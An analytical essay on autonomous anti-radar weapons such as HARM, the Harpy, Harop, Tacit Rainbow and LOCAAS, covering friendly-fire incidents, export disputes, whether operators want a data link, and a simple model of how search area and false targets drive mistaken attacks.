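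When operators fire a missile towards an area before any radar there has transmitted, the seeker makes the final choice of target. Scharre and Horowitz argue that HARM is impractical for searching a wide area this way. With a maximum range of 90 kilometres, it is in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so they conclude that it is useful only when fired at a specific radar. The Harpy, by contrast, can fly for at least 2.7 hours.

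That argument is sound for a missile whose only purpose is to destroy a radar, but it is weaker when an air force wants to stop radars from transmitting while its bombers pass. A HARM that finds no signal has still served its purpose if the radar crews kept their radars off for fear of it. An aircrew firing pre-emptively in this way may have a particular site in mind or only a general idea of where the defences are.

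Pre-emptive firing is still in use. In June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that fighters escorting the bombers that struck Iranian nuclear sites had used "high-speed suppression weapons" against potential air defences. He knew of no shots fired at the bombers on their way in. In January 2026 he described how US aircraft disabled Venezuelan air defences ahead of the helicopters that raided Caracas. He did not name the weapons either time. HARM and AARGM fit his description of the Iranian operation well, but US aircraft could have used many kinds of weapon in Venezuela. Neither account shows whether crews had chosen individual radars.

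Writers disagree about whether anti-radiation missiles are autonomous weapons. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, counts them as autonomous, using a definition close to the one in the US directive. Scharre and Horowitz class HARM with ordinary homing missiles because a person has chosen the radar. Their approach better describes an attack on a known radar, while Wood's broader reading fits the same missile when it is fired towards whatever might transmit.

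The distinction affects when an operator must meet the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator who has chosen a specific target must verify it before launch. If the operator has chosen only a category of target, the timing is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must still complete the check before launch. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it until the weapon has found that object. On this view, a crew can complete verification before launch only if it fires at a known radar rather than into an area.

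### USS Worden, 1972

In April 1972, during air raids on Haiphong, US aircraft mistakenly fired two Shrikes that struck USS *Worden*, an American guided-missile frigate in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack killed one sailor, wounded others and badly damaged the ship's equipment.

An aircrew may have mistaken the ship's radar for one on shore, or the missiles may have switched to it from another signal. In either case, the seekers could not correct the error. A Shrike followed a strong signal in the band its seeker covered, and *Worden*, like any warship guarding against air attack, had powerful radars running.

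### Sofia, 1999

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neutral Bulgaria. Nobody was hurt. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, which fired in self-defence. The radar then switched off, and the missile strayed from its target.

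The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reported that the radar was near the Bulgarian border. Analysts who spoke to the newspaper speculated that Yugoslav forces might have deliberately provoked the shot and then switched the radar off. Any crew under attack had good reason to switch off its radar, even without such a plan.

The analysts also said that a HARM without a signal would fly to the end of its 30-mile range before falling. That range is doubtful because a diagram in the same report gives 50 miles, and CBS News puts the house 40 miles from the border. A HARM would cover 40 miles in about three minutes.

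Shea's explanation is plausible, but he gave it the day after the attack, while NATO was still investigating. The shutdown explains why the missile lost its target, but it doesn't explain as well why the missile came down in a suburb. The missile may have kept flying, or it may have picked up another transmitter, since a capital with an airport has its own radars. Neither report rules out another transmitter.

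The Sofia accident was one of several. In a written answer that June, recorded in Hansard (1999), the British government said that six missiles had fallen on Bulgarian territory during the conflict, injuring no one. NATO had admitted that five came from its aircraft, and the sixth was probably Yugoslav. The government's answer does not identify the missile types, so it can't show how often radar shutdown was the cause.

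### The Patriot battery near Najaf, 2003

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported US Central Command's account that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, and that the missile damaged the radar without causing American casualties. A spokesman said that "all parties involved executed according to their training".

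If that is right, the missile worked as designed by homing on a radar that was tracking the aircraft, and the mistake was about whose radar it was. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a newsletter article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, says the Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot. The pilot had reason to react quickly. A Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing its crew of two, and other pilots described repeated lock-ons by Patriot radars. One of them remarked that the damaged battery was at least "one radar they can't target us with any more". That remark shows how little some aircrews trusted the Patriots, but it is not evidence that the F-16 pilot knowingly fired on one.

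The best official account is the Defense Science Board's (2005) review of the Patriot's performance in the war. The Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the F-16 as firing on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". It also warns that these incidents involved complex chains of failures and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

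The board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that the Patriot relied too heavily on automatic operation, and that US air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the battlefield. It said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The failure to share information is most relevant to the F-16 pilot's mistake. The identification system helps a radar crew recognise an aircraft, but a pilot cannot use it to find out who is operating a radar on the ground. The pilot needed up-to-date information about where friendly batteries were.

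Fear of anti-radiation missiles had made the Patriots more dangerous to friendly aircraft. They had no general role against aircraft in that war but could defend themselves against such missiles. The board reports that in one of the two cases where Patriots fired on coalition aircraft, the system had classified the aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, who said a Patriot should be able to tell a fairly slow aircraft from a rocket, and that if it could not, its crews needed much stricter rules of engagement.

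A better emitter library might have helped the F-16 pilot, since the United States knows its own radars' signals. But recognising a Patriot would have shown that the radar was friendly only because Iraq had no Patriots. In Ukraine, both sides operate Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, and a Russian S-300 radar can transmit the same kind of signal as a Ukrainian one. The signal identifies the type of equipment, and people have to work out who owns it from its position and other intelligence. The signal also does not show what is next to the radar, such as a clinic.

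### Civil radars as false targets

CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists the suppression of enemy air defences among the missions suited to autonomous targeting, partly because military and civilian targets are easier to tell apart in that mission. This is largely true of radars that guide missiles. Such a radar concentrates on tracking one aircraft, which produces a distinctive signal. An airport radar turns at a steady rate and sweeps past each aircraft every few seconds. A seeker that measures how the signal rises and falls should seldom confuse the two.

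Military and civil search radars are harder to tell apart because they do much the same work. A simple radar must wait for the echo of one pulse before it sends the next. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and must go out and back, so a radar that sends a pulse every T microseconds can measure distances up to 150 × T metres without ambiguity. To measure out to 300 kilometres, it must leave about 2,000 microseconds between pulses. This applies equally to air force radars watching for bombers and civil radars guiding airliners, so they may well have similar intervals between pulses.

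Frequency alone does not always distinguish one type of radar from another. Airport radars commonly use 2.7 to 2.9 gigahertz, a band in which some weather radars also work. Many ships' navigation radars transmit at around 9.4 gigahertz, close to the frequencies of some military radars. A missile's library of radar signals can combine frequency with pulse length, pulse rhythm and rotation rate, and each extra feature rules out some false matches. But modern military radars can change several of these features, and their crews may save some settings for wartime so that enemies cannot record them beforehand. Engineers must then either widen the library's matching limits or accept that the missile will fail to recognise some targets.

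Armed forces don't publish how often their libraries confuse civil and military radars, and none of the three attacks above is known to have involved a civil radar. The concern is therefore based on the overlap between civil and military signals, not on a record of accidents. Airports and weather stations don't move, so planners can reduce the danger considerably by marking them on a map and keeping missiles away from them, if the missiles can navigate accurately and users set the limits correctly.

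Ships are harder to target because they move. Warships often carry the same commercial navigation radars as merchant ships, and a captain who wants to avoid attention may switch off everything else. A missile that homes on this signal could attack a fishing boat, but programming it to ignore the signal would also make it ignore the warship. Better signal matching would not help if both vessels used the same radar model.

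## How the Harpy searches for and attacks radars

HARM has only a few minutes to find a transmitting radar. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), carries a similar seeker in a small propeller-driven aircraft that can stay in the air for hours. It has a wingspan of a little over two metres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour. It carries an explosive warhead and destroys itself when it strikes.

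Most public information about the Harpy comes from the companies that sell it. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, describe 24 loitering munitions using brochures, press reports and other open sources. They warn that they haven't used the weapons or seen them tested, and can't tell whether armed forces use all the automatic functions that makers advertise. The sortie below follows IAI's description, and a real crew might restrict the weapon more tightly.

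### One sortie

Planners first decide where enemy radars might appear and which types to attack. The crew then gives the Harpy a route, an area to wait in, and the radar signals that count as targets. IAI advertises that crews can launch the weapon "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

The Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies itself to the waiting area. There it circles while its seeker compares incoming radar pulses with stored signals, much as HARM's does. It keeps circling unless a signal matches, in which case it turns towards the source and dives. Nobody approves the attack, and the original version had no operator link through which anyone could.

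IAI advertises a vertical dive in its October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, and says the dive makes the warhead more lethal. A vertical dive also avoids the long misses along the ground that a shallow dive can cause.

If the radar shuts down while the Harpy is diving, the Harpy aborts the attack and returns to its waiting pattern, according to Watts and Bode. A HARM would instead fly on to the radar's estimated position. The crew that launched an original Harpy cannot call off its attack, but the radar's crew can make it break off by shutting down the radar.

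The Harpy eventually runs low on fuel. Watts and Bode report that crews can program a later version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or crash in an area they have set aside if it cannot find its intended target.

The farther a weapon has to fly to reach an area, the less time it can wait there. A weapon with endurance E that flies at speed v to an area at distance d can wait there for E − d/v. A Harpy with nine hours of endurance that flies 200 kilometres at top speed can wait about 7.9 hours. If the area is 1,000 kilometres away, it can wait about 3.6 hours.

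### Hours instead of minutes

| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | From 2.7 to 9 hours, depending on the source |
| Time to cover 10 km | 30 seconds | Over 3 minutes |
| What the crew usually knows at launch | The direction or position of a radar | An area where radars may transmit |
| If the radar goes silent | Flies on to the estimated position | Breaks off and waits again |
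| Launched from | Combat aircraft | Truck or ship |

The extra time matters most against crews who transmit briefly. Suppose a radar comes on for 30 seconds every 20 minutes. If a HARM arrives at a random moment and can detect signals throughout its 4.5-minute flight, it has a (270 + 30) / 1,200, or 25%, chance of detecting the radar. A Harpy that loiters for 7.9 hours will detect about 24 transmissions.

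A Harpy can detect a brief radar transmission more easily than it can hit the radar. At top speed in level flight, it covers only about 1.5 kilometres in 30 seconds, and somewhat more in a dive. If a radar 10 kilometres away transmits for only 30 seconds, it will be silent long before the Harpy arrives. Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026) describes the Harpy as a weapon for catching radars that switch on just long enough to get a fix. That is plausible for detection, but a strike would require the Harpy to be close already or the crew to leave the radar on for longer.

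Like HARM, a Harpy can be useful without striking anything, because radar crews may keep their radars off for fear of it. An air force using HARM would have to send aircraft repeatedly to keep radars off all afternoon, while a few Harpys launched from trucks could do it without putting a pilot at risk.

A Harpy crew chooses only an area and a class of signals, and the weapon attacks whichever matching radar it finds, so writers often cite it as an autonomous weapon already in service. Crews could use HARM and ALARM in a similar way, but those missiles could search only briefly.

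### Tacit Rainbow and the Drone Anti-Radar

Several countries worked on radar-hunting loitering munitions in the 1980s, largely because air forces wanted a weapon that could stay in the area after specialist anti-radar aircraft had left. According to Air Power Australia, a defence analysis website, defenders tended to turn off their radars while those aircraft were clearing a path for a strike, and could turn them back on once the aircraft had gone.

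The American project was Tacit Rainbow, Northrop's small jet-powered missile. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*, bombers or fighters would have launched it in swarms ahead of the main force. Each missile would have flown to a programmed area, searched for radars, and resumed patrolling if its target switched off. The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow* gives its claimed loiter time as 80 minutes. *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* adds that the US Army was to get a version fired from its rocket launchers.

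Tacit Rainbow first flew from an aircraft in July 1984 but never entered service. The museum attributes its cancellation in 1991 to the budget. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow* (1991) shows why the programme had become easy to cut. The Air Force gave Northrop a contract in September 1981 with a target cost of $110.9 million and expected development to finish by July 1983, but it did not clearly state what the missile had to do until 1985. By then, Air Force officials had known for two years that the design did not meet its specification.

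In 1986 the Air Force restructured the contract and capped the government's share at $372.2 million. Northrop passed the cap in early 1989 and had to pay for the remaining work itself. The Navy left the programme that April. Auditors put the cost of the whole programme, including production, at about $4 billion. They also cited an earlier report from Congress's auditors, who found that the Air Force planned to commit to production before showing that the missile worked in realistic tests. These explanations concern money, design and management, and don't support the idea that the United States dropped Tacit Rainbow because it would choose its own targets.

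West Germany's Drone Anti-Radar was closer to the Harpy. It began in the early 1980s as a joint project with the United States, and the aircraft maker Dornier did the German work. The drone had a propeller and a delta wing, weighed 110 kilograms at launch, and could fly for up to three hours. A truck could carry 18 of them. Crews would have loaded the target signals before launch, and the drone would have scanned for them in flight. It was also meant to look like a larger aircraft on radar, to draw fire away from piloted ones.

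Dornier never produced a workable seeker for it. The end of the Cold War removed the expected opponent, and Germany ended the project in 1994. Although library matching is simple in principle, it was hard to fit into a small, cheap aircraft that had to cover many kinds of radar.

### Where the Harpy came from

According to the best-supported account of the Harpy's origin, the South African missile maker Kentron sold IAI the designs for a loitering drone, the ARD-10, in the late 1980s. IAI developed the Harpy from those designs and first tested it in 1989.

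The Harpy was first tested five years before Germany cancelled its Drone Anti-Radar project. This rules out another account of the Harpy's origin, that Israel based it on project documents bought after the cancellation. German work could still have influenced later versions, and the two aircraft look alike. Israel has called the Harpy its own design, but it said so during an export dispute with the United States, when its main point was that the weapon contained no American parts. The claim is therefore weak evidence against a South African contribution.

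IAI says in its October 2025 brochure that the Harpy has over 40 years of operational experience. That would put it in service by 1985, four years before its first test. The company may be counting development work, or all its loitering munitions.

### Range, endurance and frequencies

IAI has since produced three weapons related to the original Harpy. The Harpy NG ("New Generation"), shown at the Singapore Airshow in 2016, has longer range and endurance and a more capable seeker. The Harop, unveiled in 2009, has a camera and an operator. The Mini Harpy, from 2019, combines a radar seeker with a camera in a much smaller aircraft.

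| Version | Range | Endurance | Radar frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 200 km, or 200 to 1,000 km | At least 2.7 hours, 6 to 9 hours, or 9 hours | 2 to 18 GHz |
| Harpy NG | Longer than the original | 9 hours | 0.8 to 18 GHz |
| Harop | 200 km, or 200 to 1,000 km | 6 to 9 hours | None; it uses a camera |
| Mini Harpy | 100 km | 80 to 120 minutes | IAI gives no figure |

Watts and Bode, citing IAI, give the Harpy and Harop a range of 200 kilometres. Palladyne AI, an American company that now has rights to build them, gives 200 to 1,000 kilometres. Fuel doesn't limit the Harpy to 200 kilometres, since it could fly more than 1,600 kilometres in nine hours at 185 kilometres per hour. The lower figure may be the range of the Harop's radio link, which is also published as 200 kilometres. For a Harpy without a link, it may be how far the weapon can fly and still have most of its nine hours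 left to wait for a target.

The endurance figures probably refer to different models. Scharre and Horowitz gave the 2.7-hour figure in 2015, a year before the Harpy NG appeared. IAI may since have replaced the original with the newer version and kept the old name. If so, combining the 1989 weapon's record with the endurance in the current brochure would mix up two different weapons.

Sources also disagree about the Mini Harpy's weight and endurance. At its launch, IAI said the weapon weighed 45 kilograms and could fly for 120 minutes, according to Lappin's report for the defence publisher Janes, *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI now lists 50 kilograms and "at least 80 minutes". The weapon may have become heavier during development, or the 80 minutes may be a guaranteed minimum.

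The change in frequency coverage matters more for control than the other differences. The original Harpy could not detect a radar transmitting below 2 gigahertz, whatever its crew had programmed. The Harpy NG can attack radars that work between 1 and 2 gigahertz. These include many long-range search radars, but also many of the civil radars that track airliners between airports, often at around 1.3 gigahertz. With the newer seeker, the crew has to exclude civil radars through the signals it stores and the area it chooses.

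### The data link, the Harop and the Mini Harpy

Around 2000, IAI began to add an operator link to the Harpy. FlightGlobal reported that the new version would have a camera alongside its radar seeker. Users would send a "squadron" of Harpys to an area, where they would circle as before while receiving continuous updates about possible targets. A ground station or an aircraft would set the order of attack.

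This kind of link lets a person assign a specific radar to a specific Harpy. It restores some of the choice of target that the original Harpy's crew gave up at launch, and it prevents several weapons from diving on the same radar while another is missed. It doesn't necessarily give the person a close look at the target or the final decision before impact. FlightGlobal's reports describe target allocation and priority but don't mention approval of each attack.

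The Harop gives its operator a larger role. It flies itself to a holding area, and the operator directs it towards a target area, watches video from its camera, picks a target and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the chosen object and dives on it. According to Watts and Bode, IAI advertises that the operator can also call off the attack. In homing-missile terms, the Harop locks on after launch, but a person chooses the target at that moment.

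Some sources describe the Harop as autonomous, like the Harpy. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say that it homes on radars by itself, and a joint press release from Palladyne AI and IAI in June 2026 described both weapons as designed to search for and engage targets autonomously. But a person aims the usual Harop through a camera. Watts and Bode list only cameras among its sensors, and Palladyne AI's own table of versions lists cameras and a "man in the loop". Without a radar seeker, the Harop can't home on a radar signal. The analysts may have confused it with the Harpy, or some customers may have a version with an extra seeker.

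The Mini Harpy can attack a transmitting radar by itself, or an operator can use its camera to attack something that isn't transmitting. Watts and Bode describe a third arrangement in which the radar seeker detects a signal and points the camera at its source, so the operator can inspect the target before approving the attack. When IAI announced the weapon, it stressed that operators keep control "up to the last moment". IAI's current page for the weapon lists fully autonomous operation as an option.

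That combination addresses a weakness of the original Harpy, which could not check what surrounded a radar. With a camera, an operator can see whether the target is a launcher in a field or a radar beside a row of houses, and act accordingly. The camera can also follow a radar vehicle after it stops transmitting, so switching off the radar no longer protects the vehicle.

### Do operators want a link?

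This history suggests that armed forces prefer an operator link when they can have one. The Harpy already worked without a link, yet IAI added one, and at least one customer bought the result. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that makers advertise most loitering munitions as having a person in the loop, with a two-way link and a way to abort. Bode and Watts treat the Harpy as the exception.

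The preference is less clear than it looks, because the link and the camera were introduced together. In the 1990s, recognising a parked launcher in video was far harder for software than matching a radar signal, so any weapon meant for targets that don't transmit needed a person to watch the video over a link. Buyers of the Harop may have wanted to attack a wider range of targets and accepted an operator because this required one.

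The Harpy with the data link is a better test of whether air forces buy links because they worry about mistaken attacks, since radars remained its main targets. But its link reportedly helped with coordination. An air force that wants to spread 20 weapons over 20 radars has reason to buy a link even if it doesn't worry about mistaken attacks.

IAI also still sells the autonomous mode. Its brochure of October 2025, some 25 years after the first reports of a data link, calls the Harpy "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and does not mention an operator link. Some customers evidently want a weapon that can attack without one, since IAI would have little reason to advertise this autonomy if every customer saw it as a defect. A Harpy flies towards air defences, where jamming is likely, and a weapon that needs approval for each attack is useless there once its link fails.

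At most, the sales record suggests that operators value a link when it lets them do something new, and that some don't want to depend on it. Brochures are better evidence of what a manufacturer thinks will sell than of how crews use the weapon. Outsiders wouldn't know if a crew never used the Mini Harpy's autonomous mode.

### Exports and the dispute over China

Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy. China's purchase caused the most trouble. FlightGlobal reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for "a large number" of Harpys with the data link. Other accounts date the sale to 1994 and put it at about $55 million. These are almost certainly not the same contract, since the data link came several years after 1994. China may have placed a second order, or the larger figure may include later work.

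In 2004, China sent Harpys back to Israel for an upgrade included in its contract. The United States feared that China would use them against Taiwanese and American forces in a war over Taiwan, and demanded that Israel keep the weapons and cancel the contract. Israel replied that it had designed the Harpy itself and that the weapon contained no American subsystems. In 2005, Israel returned the Harpys without the upgrade, which satisfied neither side fully. The United States suspended Israel from its security partnership in the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. Israel announced its readmission in November 2005.

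The dispute was about who owned the weapon. The American objection would have applied equally to a missile with an operator, and it didn't lead to any attempt to restrict weapons that select which radar to attack.

Taiwan later built a very similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang, which searches for radar signals and carries a camera. Watts and Bode cite a description of it as a near-copy of the Harpy, but officials at its developer, the state-run National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, called the resemblance coincidental. According to press reports, the Chien Hsiang can abort an attack and resume circling when a radar switches off. A trailer carries 12 of them, and Taiwan planned to have 104 by 2025.

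The Chien Hsiang has a published range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of five hours. At its reported top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, it would fly only 925 kilometres in five hours, so at least one of the three numbers is slightly wrong. Some accounts also list a waiting time of 100 hours, which is almost certainly a mistake for an aircraft of this size.

Orders for the later versions have spread further, and the reported users of the Harop include Azerbaijan, India, Morocco and Turkey. In 2023, Estonia ordered long-range loitering munitions from IAI for more than €100 million. The Estonian procurement agency displayed a model of a Mini Harpy at the signing (Fiorenza, 2023), but that doesn't prove which weapon it bought.

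### The combat record

Nearly all the well-known combat reports concern the Harop. Azerbaijan reportedly used it against Armenian forces in 2016, possibly its first use in combat. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said a Harop hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven people. Watts and Bode also cite reports of Harop attacks on artillery and air defences in that fighting.

Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, this time to destroy air-defence systems. Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to Azerbaijan's president, called them very effective, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The loss of Armenian air defences was one of the most visible features of the war, but other drones also took part, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the Harop caused.

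An Israeli Harop also reportedly destroyed a Syrian air-defence vehicle in May 2018, and Israel reportedly used Harops in an attack on Syrian forces in December 2024. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India sent several types of Israeli-designed drone, including the Harop, against military sites in and around Karachi, Lahore and Rawalpindi. Pakistan claimed to have destroyed most of them. Pakistani security sources later said 77 Indian drones had been shot down, but that total includes more than one type and no independent source has confirmed it.

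An operator normally selects the Harop's target, so these attacks provide little evidence about how a weapon behaves when it selects its own. If the Armenian account of the bus attack is right, an operator probably chose the bus from a video picture. An original Harpy could not have selected it, because a bus doesn't transmit a radar signal.

Much less is documented about the Harpy's own use in combat. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochure but names no battle, date or user. In a joint press release, IAI and Palladyne AI credit the Harpy and Harop together with proven success against air defences, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. India has bought both weapons, so some of the drones it used in 2025 could have been Harpys, but a report of an Israeli-made drone near a radar site doesn't establish that.

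Even a confirmed Harpy strike would not show whether the weapon had chosen its own target, because a person could have assigned the radar over the data link. Bode and Watts, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote in 2023 that it remained unclear whether anyone had fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. Military secrecy could explain this, since an air force gains little by disclosing how it attacks radars. Another possible explanation is that users have seldom sent the weapon out to choose a target alone.

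The lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. To estimate how often Harpys attack the wrong radar, an analyst would need unpublished data on how many sorties they have flown in the autonomous mode, what else was transmitting nearby, and what they hit.

### The plan to build it in the United States

On 8 June 2026, IAI and the American company Palladyne AI announced that Palladyne AI would have exclusive rights to produce and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States. Palladyne AI will adapt them to American requirements and make parts there, while IAI supplies engineering help and the main subsystems. The agreement offers the Pentagon a weapon for nearly the same job as Tacit Rainbow, which it cancelled more than three decades earlier.

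It has no firm American customer for that job yet. Breaking Defense reported that Palladyne AI would first enter the weapons in an Army competition for a munition that can attack air-defence systems more than 100 kilometres away. The Army expected to award a prototype agreement worth $100 million to $200 million in October 2026. Ben Wolff, the company's chief executive, said that no Army requirement yet asked for a weapon that homes on radar signals, so he would present that ability as an extra, without knowing whether anyone would want it.

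Palladyne AI also wants to add software called SwarmOS, which would let the drones share sensor data with each other, with other aircraft and vehicles, and with control consoles. Wolff said that it would run on the existing hardware and, as he described it, would not change the radar seeker's matching method. The weapon would again have a link, though its makers still advertise that it needs none. Palladyne AI's product page, *HARPY*, still calls it "fully autonomous".

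## How search area and false targets drive mistaken attacks

The Harpy recognises its targets by their radar transmissions. A parked missile launcher transmits nothing, so a weapon that hunts launchers has to recognise them by shape, and many lorries have a similar shape. From 1990 to about 2005 the US Air Force worked on such a weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), but never put it into service.

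### The LOCAAS programme

LOCAAS was a jet-powered munition less than a metre long. According to *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, it weighed 45 kilograms, flew at 370 kilometres per hour for about 30 minutes, and searched from a height of about 230 metres. Its seeker scanned the ground with a laser and timed the reflections to measure the shapes of objects below. The munition attacked if a shape matched one in its library.

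Work writes that LOCAAS was a response to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles and quickly drove their launchers away. The research began slightly earlier, in 1990 according to Warwick in FlightGlobal, and the missile directory describes an early version as an anti-tank weapon for bombers. In the last of three flights of an unpowered version, the munition picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tanks. The result was encouraging, but the array contained only military vehicles, and a real search would also pass over lorries and buses.

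Work gives the search area as 62 square miles, about 160 square kilometres, after a flight of up to 70 miles (113 kilometres). The Federation of American Scientists' programme description, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, last updated in 1999, gives 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. The area the munition could search depended on how far it had already flown, because it used the same fuel to reach the area and to search it. At its published speed and endurance, it could fly about 185 kilometres. A flight of 70 miles left about 72 kilometres for searching, so Work's figure implies that the seeker covered a strip about 2.2 kilometres wide. If the search began after only 40 kilometres, the munition could cover about 320 square kilometres and would pass over twice as many vehicles.

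The programme's managers knew this was a problem. A briefing slide, FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, lists advanced recognition software as "required to limit false alarms encountered during wide area search". The Air Force planned to carry the seeker on aircraft over at least three regions, for four weeks each, to test it against different backgrounds. The U.S. Air Force's *Conventional Weapons Technology* (2003), a budget document, lists "determine target false alarm rate" as one purpose of the free-flight tests, but the Air Force did not publish the rate.

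### Why LOCAAS never entered service

Work attributes the decision to Pentagon leaders' fear of mistaken attacks, especially over larger areas or longer flights, and to the cost and vulnerability of an operator link. The programme documents show that people worried about mistaken attacks, but not that this worry ended the programme. They also show that the Air Force developed and tested an operator link, which complicates that part of Work's explanation.

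The first plans for the link, in the 2003 budget, were for coordinating attacks and reporting damage. By 2005 its purpose had changed, and the U.S. Air Force's *Conventional Weapons Technology* (2006) describes a link for giving the munition a new target after launch. According to the manufacturer's statement in Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), a LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles over Florida on 21 October 2005, and an operator redirected it in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the company counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead. According to the missile directory, Lockheed Martin added the link because commanders would often not want an attack that nobody could stop.

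That explanation dates from 2006 and is good support for Work's claim about the worry. But LOCAAS did not enter service with the link either. The link's cost may have been part of the reason, since the Air Force wanted each munition to cost less than $30,000 in 1994 prices, which left little money for a satellite radio.

Judging by the budgets, LOCAAS also seems to have lost out to other projects. Programme officials had once expected the tests to lead to full development, possibly as a weapon for the Predator drone, Norris reported for FlightGlobal. Then funding for the Air Force's guidance project, which included LOCAAS, fell from $22.9 million in fiscal year 2003 to a planned $8.9 million in 2004. The Air Force said this was because the demonstration was entering a cheaper phase. Its February 2006 plans for the next two years did not name LOCAAS but included a small data link for redirecting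 weapons in flight and a new miniature munition that could attack more than once. The missile directory still listed a decision on buying LOCAAS as pending that September. Military Periscope's reference entry, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, records that the programme was cancelled.

Work, writing in 2021, explains the decision by quoting a rule from the 2012 directive, which did not yet exist when the Air Force was testing LOCAAS. He doesn't name the leaders or date their decision. Fear of mistaken attacks probably counted against LOCAAS, but the public record doesn't show that it was the main reason.

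### A model of one search

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology worked out how often a weapon like LOCAAS would attack the wrong thing. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived formulas for the chance of each outcome. They built on Jacques (2002), *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*.

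In the simplest version, a munition sweeps an area once. The area contains one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and a number of false objects scattered at random. A false object is similar enough to the target in size or shape that the seeker can mistake it for one. The target and the false objects don't move. The munition attacks the first object its seeker accepts as a target and is destroyed in the attack.

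Two numbers determine the result. The first, p, is the chance that the seeker recognises the real target when it passes over it. The second is

x = false objects per km² × chance of mistaking one × area in km².

Here, x is the average number of mistakes the seeker would make if it swept the whole area without attacking anything. The chance that it would make none is e^(−x).

To attack the real target, the munition must reach it without attacking something else on the way, and then recognise it. If the target is near the start of the sweep, there is little time for a mistake. If it is at the very end, the chance of getting there is only e^(−x). Averaged over all possible positions, the chance of reaching it is (1 − e^(−x))/x, so

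chance of attacking the real target = p × (1 − e^(−x))/x.

The munition attacks nothing only if it fails to recognise the real target, which has a chance of 1 − p, and also makes no mistake anywhere in the area. Any other outcome is a mistaken attack, so

chance of a mistaken attack = 1 − p × (1 − e^(−x))/x − (1 − p) × e^(−x).

Kish and colleagues give both formulas in different symbols. Jacques had already derived the fraction in the first formula and compared his calculations with simulated searches, whose results were within about 6% of his. The comparison checks the algebra more than the assumptions, because the simulation also scattered false objects at random.

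### Vehicles and radars

Suppose a seeker searches 160 square kilometres, recognises the real target 90% of the time, and mistakes 1% of the false objects it encounters for the target. Assume there are 0.5 similar vehicles per square kilometre when the target is a vehicle, but only 0.01 similar radars per square kilometre when it is a radar. These densities are illustrative, not measured.

| | Vehicles | Radars |
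|---|---|---|
| False objects per km² | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Average number in the area | 80 | 1.6 |
| x | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Attacks the real target | 62% | 89% |
| Attacks something else | 34% | 0.9% |
| Attacks nothing | 4% | 10% |

The seeker is equally good in both cases, but it makes far fewer mistaken attacks when looking for radars because it has far fewer chances to make one. To make as few among the vehicles, it would have to mistake only one in 5,000 of them for a target, instead of one in 100.

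Jacques similarly reported that earlier analyses had found the rate of false target attacks per square kilometre to be the most critical factor in the success of such weapons. He pointed out that this rate depends on the place as well as the seeker. It would be much lower for a weapon searching for a Scud launcher in the desert than for one searching for a command van near a motorway junction. Readers can therefore learn little about a weapon's risk from a single error rate in a test report unless the report also describes where the test took place.

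Search area affects x in the same way as density. With the same seeker and 0.5 similar vehicles per square kilometre, the chances change with area as follows.

| Area searched | Attacks the real target | Attacks something else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km² | 82% | 10% |
| 80 km² | 74% | 19% |
| 160 km² | 62% | 34% |
| 320 km² | 45% | 53% |

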